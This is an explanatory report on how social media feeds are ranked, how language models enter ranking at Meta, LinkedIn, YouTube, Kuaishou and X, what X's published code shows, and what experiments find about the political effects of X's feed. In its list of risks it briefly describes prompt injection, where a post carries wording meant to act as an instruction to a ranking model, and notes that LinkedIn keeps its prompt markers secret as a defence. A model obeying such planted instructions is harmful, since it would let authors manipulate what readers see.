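# Risks of letting large language models rank what billions of people see

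## How feeds are ranked and where language models enter

A social media feed is the personalised list of posts that a platform shows a user. The platform's ranker scores candidate posts and puts them in order. People see only a small fraction of the available posts, so the order largely determines which ones they see. For years platforms have trained their rankers to predict what users will click, like, watch or reply to. They are now introducing large language models (LLMs, or language models), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to read, write and follow written instructions.

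On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that 3.6 billion people a day use at least one of the company's apps, which include Facebook and Instagram. Ranking such feeds has several parts, and whether language models make the feeds better or worse depends heavily on which parts the models take over.

### From a request to a feed

When a LinkedIn member opens the app, the platform has a fraction of a second to choose which posts to show. It first gathers candidates from the member's connections and from people the member does not know. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the second group that retrieves 2,000 posts from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds. Platforms also remove posts that break their rules, come from blocked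 accounts or have already been shown to the user.

Then comes scoring. LinkedIn's current ranker, which Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, set out in detail, typically scores 512 posts per request. For each post it estimates the probability that this particular member will take each of several actions, such as liking it, commenting, sharing it, or staying on it beyond a set time (a "long dwell"). A formula folds those probabilities into one number:

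score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

LinkedIn sorts the posts by that number and applies final business rules. On many platforms, rules at this stage stop a single author from filling the screen.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the ranker gives post A a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and gives post B a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. If replies have a weight of 10, B ranks higher, with 0.34 to A's 0.20. The posts and the user are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because someone at the company decided that replies are worth more.

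That decision is a case of value specification, which means stating what a ranker should promote in a form it can act on. Such forms include a table of weights, a written instruction to a language model, and a rule that favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree (bridging-based ranking). Every ranker has a value specification, even if its designers gave it little thought.

### Engagement as a stand-in for value

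A ranker trained on engagement learns from a crude record of people's actions. Ramanujam and colleagues give their model a single label for each pairing of member and post, which is yes if the member lingered, reacted, commented or reposted, and no otherwise. An angry comment and a grateful one both count as yes, as does lingering on something upsetting. A post that answers a reader's question in five seconds, leaving them free to go and do something useful, counts as no unless they stop to like it.

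A perfect record of what each user enjoys would still omit the effects on other people. A false rumour may delight the people who pass it on and harm people who never see it. Contempt for the other political party may be fun to read but harmful in large amounts. Clicks don't measure either harm. The data also overrepresents heavy users. Hertel and colleagues note that highly active members dominate each day's training data, though they have so far seen no sign that this makes the model worse for less frequent visitors. When LinkedIn tested the new ranker against the old one, time spent rose by 2.38 percent among daily users and 0.82 percent among monthly users, with no measurable increase among new members.

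Engagement does have merits as a signal. It is plentiful, arrives within seconds, and sometimes reveals things people value but would be embarrassed to name in a survey. A feed also has to interest people, or they will stop using it. The dispute is over how much engagement differs from value. Click data cannot settle this because it doesn't show whether people valued what they clicked on, so researchers ask users directly.

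Researchers usually measure political effects with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 to 100 degrees on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. Affective polarization is the gap between people's ratings of their own political side and of the other. A voter who gives their own party 75 degrees and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50.

Different studies use different scales, so researchers often restate results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a feed that raises those ratings by 2 degrees has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small for any one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of people given the new feed would rate the other side more warmly than the average person on the old feed does, compared with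 50 percent if the feed had no effect. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, known as Cohen's d, to compare the posts that chat models select with the pool they select from. It then converts d into a share of variance explained, R² = d² / (d² + 4), so an effect of 0.1 explains about a quarter of one percent of the variance.

### Four jobs for a language model

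A company that calls its feed "AI-powered" may mean any of four quite different things.

A feed ranker may borrow only the architecture of a language model. The transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Engineers can train it on engagement records instead of text, as Meta did with HSTU. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that HSTU gathers candidates by predicting the next item in a user's history, and ranks them by predicting what the user will do with each one. In LinkedIn's ranker, each past post takes up two places in the sequence, one for the post and one for the member's response to it. Such a system can't follow a plain-English instruction to show fewer angry posts. It is still an engagement-trained ranker, though one that makes better use of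 a user's history, so all the existing concerns about ranking by engagement apply to it.

Some companies take a language model already trained on text and retrain it on engagement. The resulting model can interpret text, but it is optimized for the same target of likes, comments and viewing time. Comparing rankers to language models by size adds to the confusion. In a March engineering post about its advertising system, Meta (2026) described scaling its models to "LLM-scale & complexity", which describes their size and intricacy but does not establish whether they process text.

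A language-model labeller reads each post and tags or scores it for attributes such as topic, tone, quality or hostility. A separate formula then uses those labels in ranking. The labeller may misjudge a post, for example because it misreads dialect or sarcasm. Separately, the formula may misuse an accurate label, since it can use an "angry" label either to demote angry posts or to promote them.

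An instruction-following ranker reads the candidate posts and orders them according to a prompt, the written instruction given to a language model. The prompt might be "Put first whatever would help a general reader understand the day's news." This states the ranker's intended values in ordinary language, which anyone with access to the prompt can read. But "help", "general reader" and "understand" all need interpreting, and the model interprets them using tendencies it learned in training that aren't written in the prompt.

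Finally, a language model can act as a feed builder. The user describes a feed in words, and the model turns the description into searches, filters or ranking instructions. This gives the user some of the power to set the feed's values, but the model may misread the description or fill its gaps with defaults the user never chose.

Real systems can fit more than one of these categories. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) presents a LinkedIn research model that reads a member's profile and history as text, along with a written task, and predicts what the member will do next. A toy example for job recommendations tells the model to give 30 percent weight to the match between profile and job and 70 percent to the member's past activity. Any manager could read and edit that instruction, but only testing can show whether the model really weighs its evidence that way. The prompt ends with the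 question of whether the member will apply, so the model is still predicting engagement, even though its instructions are in plain English.

### Why labelling is cheaper than reading

Cost does much to determine which of these designs a large platform can afford. Consider an illustrative platform with 250 million daily users who each load the feed 10 times a day. Each load has 1,500 candidate posts, and each post is 50 tokens long, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit. If a language model read every candidate afresh for every load, it would process

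250 million × 10 × 1,500 × 50 ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 tokens a day.

Now let the platform label each new post once and store the result. With 100 million new posts a day (Elon Musk has put the volume on X at over 100 million, as Pagan and colleagues report), the labeller processes

100 million × 50 = 5 × 10^9 tokens a day,

which is 37,500 times fewer. The length of a post cancels out of that ratio. It is simply the number of times the platform would otherwise reread each new post.

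The first figure is, if anything, too low for the instruction-following ranker, since it leaves out the tokens needed to describe the user. LinkedIn tried a ranker that took all its input as text, and Hertel and colleagues found that each post needed hundreds of tokens and a member's history tens of thousands. Reading a 20,000-token history once per feed load would add another 5 × 10^13 tokens a day on the illustrative platform.

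A platform can reduce the number of tokens the language model processes in several ways. It can use a ranker that needs less compute to cut the 1,500 candidates to 50 and have the language model read only those, which brings the daily total down to about 6 × 10^12 tokens, still 1,250 times as many as labelling requires. It can also shorten the text. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026), about a search engine that ranks results with language models, identifies long candidate text as a main bottleneck and describes summarising it in advance. Finally, it can avoid rereading text that stays the same. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a LinkedIn labeller that checks which skills and qualifications a member's profile supports. The system reads the long profile once and judges 200 short candidate labels against it in one pass, which cut the work from about 770 tokens per label to about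 32.

LinkedIn saves computation in a similar way when it gathers suggested posts. A language model turns each post and each member into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives a position in an abstract space. Training moves members' embeddings closer to those of posts they engaged with and further from those of posts they scrolled past. When a member opens the app, the platform only has to find the posts with the nearest embeddings, which takes little computation.

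The labeller judges a post without knowing who will read it. Reusing that stored label for every user saves computation, but it also repeats any mistake for every user. Labels can also depend on incidental engineering choices. LinkedIn's older profile labeller answered several questions at once, and some of its answers changed when engineers changed only the order of the questions. Its replacement judges each label separately, and reordering changes at most 0.01 percent of its decisions, at least 86 times fewer than under the old method. A post labeller that answers questions in batches could have the same weakness, and an author whose post was no longer shown because of it would have no way of knowing.

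### How far the change has gone

Outside X, which has its own Grok-based system, the clearest change by late 2026 is in architecture and labelling.

Meta has done both. HSTU, its transformer for engagement records, dates from 2024. According to *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025), it comes in versions of up to 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and brought large gains in live use. The labelling is more recent and probably the bigger step for ordinary users. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the July 2026 call that every public Reel and feed post on Instagram now goes through a language model, which analyses it "across dimensions from topics to tone". The results can affect ranking, recommendations and the enforcement of content rules, so a single analysis can influence both how many people see a post and whether it stays up. Li also described agents built on language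 models that judge content quality and test ranking changes, so the models help design the ranker as well as label posts for it.

Instagram users can write prompts to tune their recommendations on a page called "Your Algo", and Facebook has a similar tool, "Shape Your Feed". These come closest to the feed builder. Li reported that over 80 percent of people who engage with the Facebook tool keep using it, which is encouraging, but retention does not measure how much a prompt changes the order of posts. Recommenders built around a language model from the start were still in development in July, at a first research milestone. Advertising was further along, since Meta had put a generative model into the system that selects candidate ads.

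YouTube's system, PLUM, starts with a language model that has already been trained. Engineers give each video a short code made of tokens, then continue the model's training on a mixture of user behaviour and text so that it learns what the codes mean. They then train it to generate the codes of videos a user is likely to want. *PLUM* (2025) reports that YouTube has launched the system for gathering candidate videos, and it lists ranking them as future work. PLUM is another example of the retrained architecture, but it keeps some of the original model's knowledge of language.

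Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has gone furthest in rebuilding the pipeline itself. Its OneRec model replaces the separate stages of gathering, rough ranking and fine ranking by generating a whole list of recommendations at once (*A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, 2025). *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) puts its operating cost at 10.6 percent of a traditional pipeline's. At the time, OneRec handled a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version, and had raised time spent by 0.54 percent in the main app and 1.24 percent in the lighter one. Kuaishou has since extended the approach to shopping with a family of models called *OneMall* (2026). OneRec, too, is trained on engagement. Set against the token counts above, its cost figure shows that a transformer can make ranking cheaper as long as it does not have to process text.

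LinkedIn has tried many ways of ranking with language models and has published what failed. 360Brew, with 150 billion parameters, handled more than 30 prediction tasks and matched or beat the live systems on past data, but in January 2025 LinkedIn still called it "pre-production". The company's text-reading feed ranker also did well on past data but never beat the existing model in live tests. It coped with posts from strangers but struggled with posts from a member's own network, because the strength of a working relationship is hard to put into a prompt. It also made poor use of plain numbers such as a count of likes. LinkedIn dropped it in favour of a transformer trained directly on up to 1,000 past posts per member, and Hertel and colleagues report that this model now ranks most of the feed's traffic. Compared with its predecessor, it raised time spent by 2.10 percent and likes, comments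 and reshares by 3.52 percent.

LinkedIn still uses language models alongside that ranker. A small one summarises each member's profile as an embedding, which helps most with members who have little history. A larger one, Meta's Llama 3 retrained on LinkedIn engagement, gathers suggested posts. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026) dates the company's public account of the rebuilt feed to 12 March 2026, and the headline of VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* sums up the change in how it gathers posts. A model that predicts clicks, comments and dwell time still sets the final order, so both outlets' accounts of language models transforming the feed are fair only for the gathering stage.

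None of these four companies has reported handing the final order of its main feed to a model that follows a written instruction. LinkedIn's failed trial predates the current generation of models, and falling prices could quickly change the cost calculation.

### The risks at issue

Five risks come up repeatedly, and they bear on the four designs unequally.

- The ranker may promote the wrong values, because weights on clicks miss what people care about or because a prompt is vague where it needed to be exact.
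- It may lean politically. A model that reads posts can favour one side through associations it absorbed in training, while one that learns only from behaviour can pick up a lean from whichever users are most active.
- Outsiders, and sometimes the company's own staff, may be unable to tell why a post rose or fell. LinkedIn's new ranker uses about 80 percent fewer input features than the old one, since the raw history replaces many signals that engineers used to define by hand. That is good engineering, and it leaves an auditor with fewer named inputs to examine.
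- Authors may manipulate it. People have always written for the algorithm, but a model that reads text is also open to prompt injection, in which a post contains wording meant to act as an instruction to the model. Ramanujam and colleagues keep secret the exact markers that divide up their prompts, to discourage such attacks.
- Control may become more concentrated. Sanjabi and Firooz present it as an advantage of 360Brew that moderation and governance can happen in one foundational model, with the benefits reaching every part of LinkedIn simultaneously. Meta is building models meant to serve posts and advertisements together. A mistake in such a model, or an order from whoever owns it, would spread just as fast.

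## X's For You feed: what the published code shows

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. Its default feed, For You, is therefore the best place to test how much outsiders can learn about a modern ranker from its code. Elon Musk, who owns X, has said repeatedly that Grok, the language model from his company xAI, would take over the ranking. The published code only partly matches this. A transformer adapted from Grok ranks the posts without reading them, while a separate Grok model reads and labels posts.

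### Announcements and releases

Twitter published its first ranking code on 31 March 2023. Musk promised that anyone interested could use it to work out, "with reasonable accuracy", what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the company then updated the repository only twice, in July 2023 and September 2025. Musk had said that the live algorithm was updated every 24 to 48 hours.

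In May 2025 Musk said that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the existing algorithm, and in October 2025 he announced that Grok would take over ranking. On 10 January 2026 he promised to publish the new code for both ordinary posts and advertisements within a week, and again every four weeks. X released it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next releases came almost four months later, on 15 May, and then on 13 August.

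TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open X's entire codebase after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it. The August release covered only the code that affects a post's visibility in For You. X has released updates more often since then. One developer who reads each release reports new ranking weights in late September, mid-October, early November and early December.

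The latest announced change concerns reading time. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had described two developments, one to better predict how long people view a post and another to identify posts they read to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X has not explained when these will reach users or how much weight they will carry relative to likes and replies.

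### How a post reaches the feed

X describes the system in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that came with the May release. When a user opens the app, the system fetches the user's recent likes, replies, shares and other activity, and the list of accounts they follow. Two components then gather candidate posts.

Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns the ones from followed accounts, in less than a millisecond. Phoenix retrieval searches the rest of X. Like LinkedIn's system for suggested posts, it compares an embedding of the user with an embedding of each post, and it picks the posts with the highest dot product. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. It is large when the lists point in a similar direction.)

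Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, subscriber-only posts the user hasn't paid for, and anything the user has already seen.

The remaining posts go to the Phoenix ranker, a transformer whose code X adapted from Grok-1, a model that xAI had released openly. Transformers use a step called attention, in which each item in a sequence draws information from other items. X restricts this step so that a candidate post can draw on the user's history but not on the other candidates. A post's score therefore does not depend on which other posts are being ranked, and X can reuse it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, X stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time can get a feed drawn from the same pool.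 The drawback of scoring posts separately is that Phoenix can give its top two scores to posts that make the same joke, so later rules have to deal with repetition.

For each candidate, Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. The May documentation lists likes, replies, reposts, quotes, clicks on the post or the author's profile, video views, photo expansions, shares, dwell and new follows. It also lists four negative actions: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of predictions at about sixty by August. X combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as LinkedIn does.

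Several adjustments follow, on the same developer's reading:

- X squeezes any negative total into a narrow band just above zero. Posts in the band keep their order relative to each other and rank below every post with a positive total.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the 15th or 16th place.
- Repeated posts by one author lose value. The second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third 43.75 percent and the fourth about 34 percent. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n−1) for an author's nth post, so nobody falls below a quarter.
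- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- A last step trades score against similarity, passing over some high-scoring posts that resemble others in the set.

The system shows 35 posts but selects 50, because a final round of visibility checks may remove some. The software that inserts advertisements may then reorder the posts to keep the ads next to suitable content.

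X says in its documentation that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That fairly describes what goes into Phoenix, but it is misleading about the feed, because people at X chose every adjustment in the list above and can quickly change any of them.

### Phoenix never sees the words

The May code contains no chat model that reads each post and decides who would like it, although Musk's talk of Grok suggests one. X states that the ranker learns relevance entirely from users' engagement sequences, and that both retrieval and ranking look up their embeddings by hashing. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns an ID number into a position in a table, and each position holds numbers adjusted in training. Phoenix therefore works from a post's ID, its author's ID and the record of who reacted to what. *x-algo*, a personal project that traces the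 May code file by file, also concludes that the ranker never reads the post, and that an author's main asset is an embedding that reflects who engages with them.

Phoenix is therefore a ranker trained on engagement, related to Meta's HSTU and LinkedIn's current model. It shares an architecture with the Grok chatbot but was trained differently and for a different job. Because Phoenix doesn't read the text of posts, an author cannot give it instructions in a post, which is an advantage over rankers that do read the text. But a new post has almost no engagement history, so its first scores must depend heavily on the author's history, and a rumour and a careful correction from the same account would start with similar predictions.

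This could change without much notice. The May release also contains tools that turn the content of posts into embeddings, and X could feed those to Phoenix. No comparably detailed account of the later releases shows whether it has done so.

### Grox, the labeller

A language model does read posts elsewhere in the system. Grox, a service X added to the published code in May, uses a Grok model to tag posts for spam, topic and breaches of X's policies. *x-algo* also describes a quality score, a "slop" score and a rating from 0 to 3 for replies to posts by large accounts. A reply rated 0 can lead to a spam label for its author.

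A label can keep a post out of the feed altogether, whatever Phoenix predicts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that apply to posts from strangers but not to posts from accounts the user follows. One reason is that X tunes some spam detectors to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms, and X evidently prefers not to hide posts from followed accounts on such weak evidence. An author labeled by mistake would still reach followers and might never discover why nobody else was responding.

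Labels can also change the sum. The developer who follows each release reports that X added labels on 19 November for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that the early December code looks up those labels for the 200 leading candidates. If a post is labeled as reply bait, its predicted replies no longer count, according to X's notes in the code. A post with a 5 percent chance of a reply and a reply weight of 20 would lose one point, more than it would gain from a like predicted with certainty. The public code is missing one last switch, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalty is in force.

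The same sort of judgement had financial consequences first. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that in July X began using an improved Grok detector to find people who solicit engagement. After three offences, they lose their share of advertising revenue and their account is referred for possible suspension. X also uses labels to assess risk for advertisers, and *x-algo* rates a post as medium risk by default if Grok has not yet scored it.

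### What the weights reward

X published its ranking weights in August, as TechCrunch reported in a story excerpted on Slashdot. These are the few dozen numbers that turn Phoenix's predictions into a score. X has not published the live model's parameters, which produce the predictions and which engineers also call weights.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives August weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. For early December, the developer tracking each release gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The two readings agree on reports and copied links, but the December figures for likes and "not interested" rest on the developer's reading alone. The code-level audit can't confirm them because it covers an older repository.

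A simplified example has two posts and counts only those two actions. Post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of "not interested". Post B has a 3 percent chance of a like and a 0.01 percent chance of "not interested".

A: 0.10 × 0.708 − 0.002 × 55.72 = 0.0708 − 0.1114 ≈ −0.041

B: 0.03 × 0.708 − 0.0001 × 55.72 = 0.0212 − 0.0056 ≈ +0.016

B ranks above A, even though the user is less than a third as likely to like B. This holds even if X still converts negative totals to tiny positive scores, as it did in August. Real scores have many more terms, and small changes in them matter. With a reply weight of 5, for example, a 1 percent chance of a reply would add 0.05 and bring A's total above zero.

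On these numbers, a post breaks even when a like is about 79 times as probable as "not interested". The same developer gives August weights of −43.2 for "not interested" and 0.5 for a like, which put the break-even ratio at about 86. The penalty has grown by 29 percent since August, but the weight on likes has grown more, so X has become slightly more lenient toward posts that annoy some of the people who see them.

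The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count reports already made. The widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore another misreading. A 1-in-10,000 chance that the viewer will report the post subtracts 0.0234 from the post's score, about as much as a 4.7 percent chance of a like would add in August. Coordinated reports might still hurt an author through moderation or later training of the model.

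In July, X also began to favour posts from mutuals, people who follow each other, as Hutchinson (2026) describes in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. The August code does this by adding 15 to the reply weight for a mutual's original posts, which raises it from 5 to 20. Such a post with a 3 percent chance of a reply then earns 0.60 from that term instead of 0.15, while one with no chance of a reply gains nothing. The change favours posts that start conversations, but it favours quarrels just as much because the formula has one weight for replies of every kind.

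The August code gave no weight to whether the user lingered and a weight of 0.004 to each predicted second of reading time. Taken at face value, thirty seconds would be worth 0.12, as much as a 24 percent chance of a like, though the model's scaling of its predictions may change that. Better predictions of reading time won't change the feed much if this weight is too small. A prediction in the formula may even have no effect, as in the December code, which gives zero weight to a score for finishing a video.

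### The code-level audit

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, have made the most systematic outside examination of X's code. A 2025 review they cite found that only one of 176 algorithm audits was based on source code, and that one dealt with news apps. They examined the older repository after its September 2025 update, not the one X opened in January 2026. In the version they examined, a model called Navi scored posts, and Phoenix was an alternative that was off by default.

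The repository has about 615,000 lines, so the two researchers worked backwards from the finished feed. They listed the components that X had publicly described as live or new, started at the code that assembles the timeline, and followed the connections to each component. They excluded code that the running system never calls. They traced every remaining signal upstream until they found its origin or reached something X had not published, which they call a dead end. Then they sorted the components into four classes.

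- Class I is fully inspectable. The code includes both the rule and its values, as with the 48-hour age limit on posts.
- In Class II the rule is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. The factor for posts from strangers has a default of 0.75 that X can override.
- In Class III the code calls an outside service or model and shows only what comes back. Grok's labels belong here.
- Class IV components appear only as a name, such as an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

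Bekavac and Mayer traced how the system would score a paying user's reply for someone who does not follow that user. They could read the rules that check the reply's age and whether the viewer has already seen it. Navi, which X had not published, then predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and all 30 ranking weights had a default of 0.0. The code multiplied the score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post was a reply, leaving 56.25 percent. This reduction was the only part of the score they could calculate, and it assumes that X uses the defaults.

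They found 13 gaps in the published code. X released most of the feed's infrastructure but withheld nearly everything that determines which post ranks highest. The missing parts include both ranking models, the live values of the weights, and the switches that determine whether the Grok labels are used at all. Grok's prompts, label definitions and topic category IDs are also missing. The code doesn't show how X computes the reputation and interest scores that it feeds to the ranker, or how it assigns verification badges other than the blue one. It also omits the whole product behind the feed's video carousel.

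Bekavac and Mayer thought three mechanisms needed further investigation. One is a label Grok gives a post for its political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. X's engineers state in a comment that the label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it. But the system can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served, along with the viewer's ID. This logging is off by default, and the code does not show where the logs would go.

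In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid blue tick by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer run, but the tick is still an input to the ranking model, which may have learned to reward it, penalise it or ignore it.

The last is the evergreen content, which can enter the candidate pool through extra routes, including one across national borders. These routes were off by default. X has not disclosed how it selects the posts.

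Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in leftover 2023 code that nothing calls. Some belong to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, which a less careful reader could have reported as a scandal. Such misreadings matter because Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, has invited users to give a chatbot the code and their account data and ask what limits their reach, according to Social Media Today. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude models themselves but checked every claim against the code. They write that they would have reported mechanisms X had abandoned if they had not tested what the system calls.

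X uses Grok to label each post once and stores the result, so the label doesn't change. But an auditor who ran the same model on the same post might get a different label, so checking X's decisions requires the stored labels as well as the prompts.

### What each release left out

The January documentation, an earlier version of *X For You Feed Algorithm*, already described Thunder, Phoenix and the Grok-derived transformer. In May, X added Grox, the code that places advertisements, and a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. *X just open sourced its algorithm* explains that the ranking weights were still missing because X did not release the file containing them. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to it, lists the remaining gaps.

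| Release | Main additions | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (older repository) | Rebuilt For You pipeline, names of 13 Grok labels | Ranking models, values of the weights, Grok prompts, live switches |
| 20 January 2026 (new repository) | Thunder, Phoenix architecture, form of the scoring formula | Ranking weights, any trained model, training data, Grox |
| 15 May 2026 | Grox, ad placement, small trained Phoenix | Ranking weights, live Phoenix model, training data |
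| 13 August 2026 | Ranking weights, visibility rules, tool showing users their labels | Live Phoenix model, training data, Grox prompts, some rule files and cutoffs, ads auction |

Some omissions are easier to justify than others. Publishing the training data would violate users' privacy because it records what they did on X. Keeping the spam cutoffs secret makes evasion harder. Bekavac and Mayer accept this reason in principle but add that outsiders cannot judge any particular omission. It is harder to see how publishing Grox's definition of low quality would cause harm, and authors could then dispute it.

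### Is published code transparency?

In January Musk wrote that the algorithm was "dumb" but that users could at least watch X improve it, and that no other social media company offered this. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the code "redacted" and said such releases create a pretence of transparency.

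Gregor Wiedemann, of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. He objects that in the new system the preferences are inside a trained model, a problem that publishing more code would not solve. On his account, the model has learned to show posts that draw many reactions, and populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and outrage, so Musk no longer has to ask programmers to write his worldview into the algorithm.

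Wiedemann is right that a preference can become hidden in this way, and the blue tick is the clearest example. Someone comparing the 2023 and 2025 code would see that a fourfold boost for paying users had gone, but could not tell whether those users had lost their advantage or the model had learned to give it to them.

The August release offers evidence both for and against his explanation of the political lean. The weights reward replies whether they are warm or furious, and Phoenix can't distinguish the two because it doesn't process their text. But the weights also lower the scores of posts that a viewer is likely to reject, mute or report, which should keep some of the abuse he describes away from people who would hate it. An insult to the other party can still score well for viewers who enjoy it. None of this requires a preference for the right, and the code alone can't establish whether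 the trained model has one.

In August, X set itself the standard that users should be able to check for limits on their own reach, judge how fair the ranking is, and learn why a given post appears in their feed. It has made real progress on reach. A new tool gives users a file of the labels on their account and posts, though Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that they need at least ten posts in the past month, and X began with a random group of accounts at least a year old. On fairness, unlike in January, outsiders can now inspect and criticise specific choices, such as the bonus for mutuals or a filter on election posts in Brazil whose code quotes the relevant statute.

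The August release is far from enough to explain why a user sees a particular post. That depends on the probabilities that the live Phoenix model assigned for that user, and outsiders do not have the model. The small version from May, which has two transformer layers, is useful for learning how the system's parts fit together but is a poor guide to what the live model predicts.

There is also no public proof that X runs the code it published. In July, as MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported, X fixed a fault that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow. Such faults can change a feed even when every published weight stays the same. The outside check that Musk promised the same month would help if the reviewers could choose what to test and repeat the test after updates. Published weights also go out of date quickly, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter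 showed us its algorithm* noted that the weights file in the 2023 release had already changed once since publication.

People who want more reach can use even incomplete code. The developer of *x-algo* turned the May release into a toolkit that drafts posts and scores them against imitations of X's predictions and Grok's labels. Auditors need access to the live model. Bekavac and Mayer suggest having it score matched posts with the author's blue tick switched on and off, which would directly measure the effect of paying for one. Doing the same with matched posts from left-wing and right-wing accounts would test Wiedemann's claim. As long as X keeps the live model private, researchers have to measure political effects from the outside, by observing what the feed shows and how it affects the people who read it.

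## What experiments and audits find about politics in X's feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on how X's feed affects political opinion. In its experiment, run in the summer of 2023, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on current issues slightly to the right. Audits during the 2024 US election also found that the feed favoured right-leaning posts. All of these data predate the Grok-derived ranker. The experiment shows that an engagement-trained feed can shift opinion, but not whether X's current system does.

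### Seven weeks on a different feed

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 percent said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

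Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment produced four groups. Two kept the feed they already had, one switched to the algorithmic feed, and one switched to the chronological feed. The researchers compared each group that switched with the group that had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

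Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. Llama 3 classified the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked the results. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with 46 percent Democrats and 21 percent Republicans.

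The difference in news was much larger. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3 percent, compared with 21.5 percent) and from entertainment accounts (51.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent).

The final survey asked about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The table gives percentages for each of the four groups. Its first row shows how closely, on average, people's priorities matched Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime.

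| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

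Switching the algorithm on moved policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It moved opinion on the Trump investigations by 0.08 and moved opinion on Ukraine towards the Kremlin's position by 0.12. An index of all these questions moved by 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of the people who switched would be more conservative than the average person who stayed on the chronological feed.

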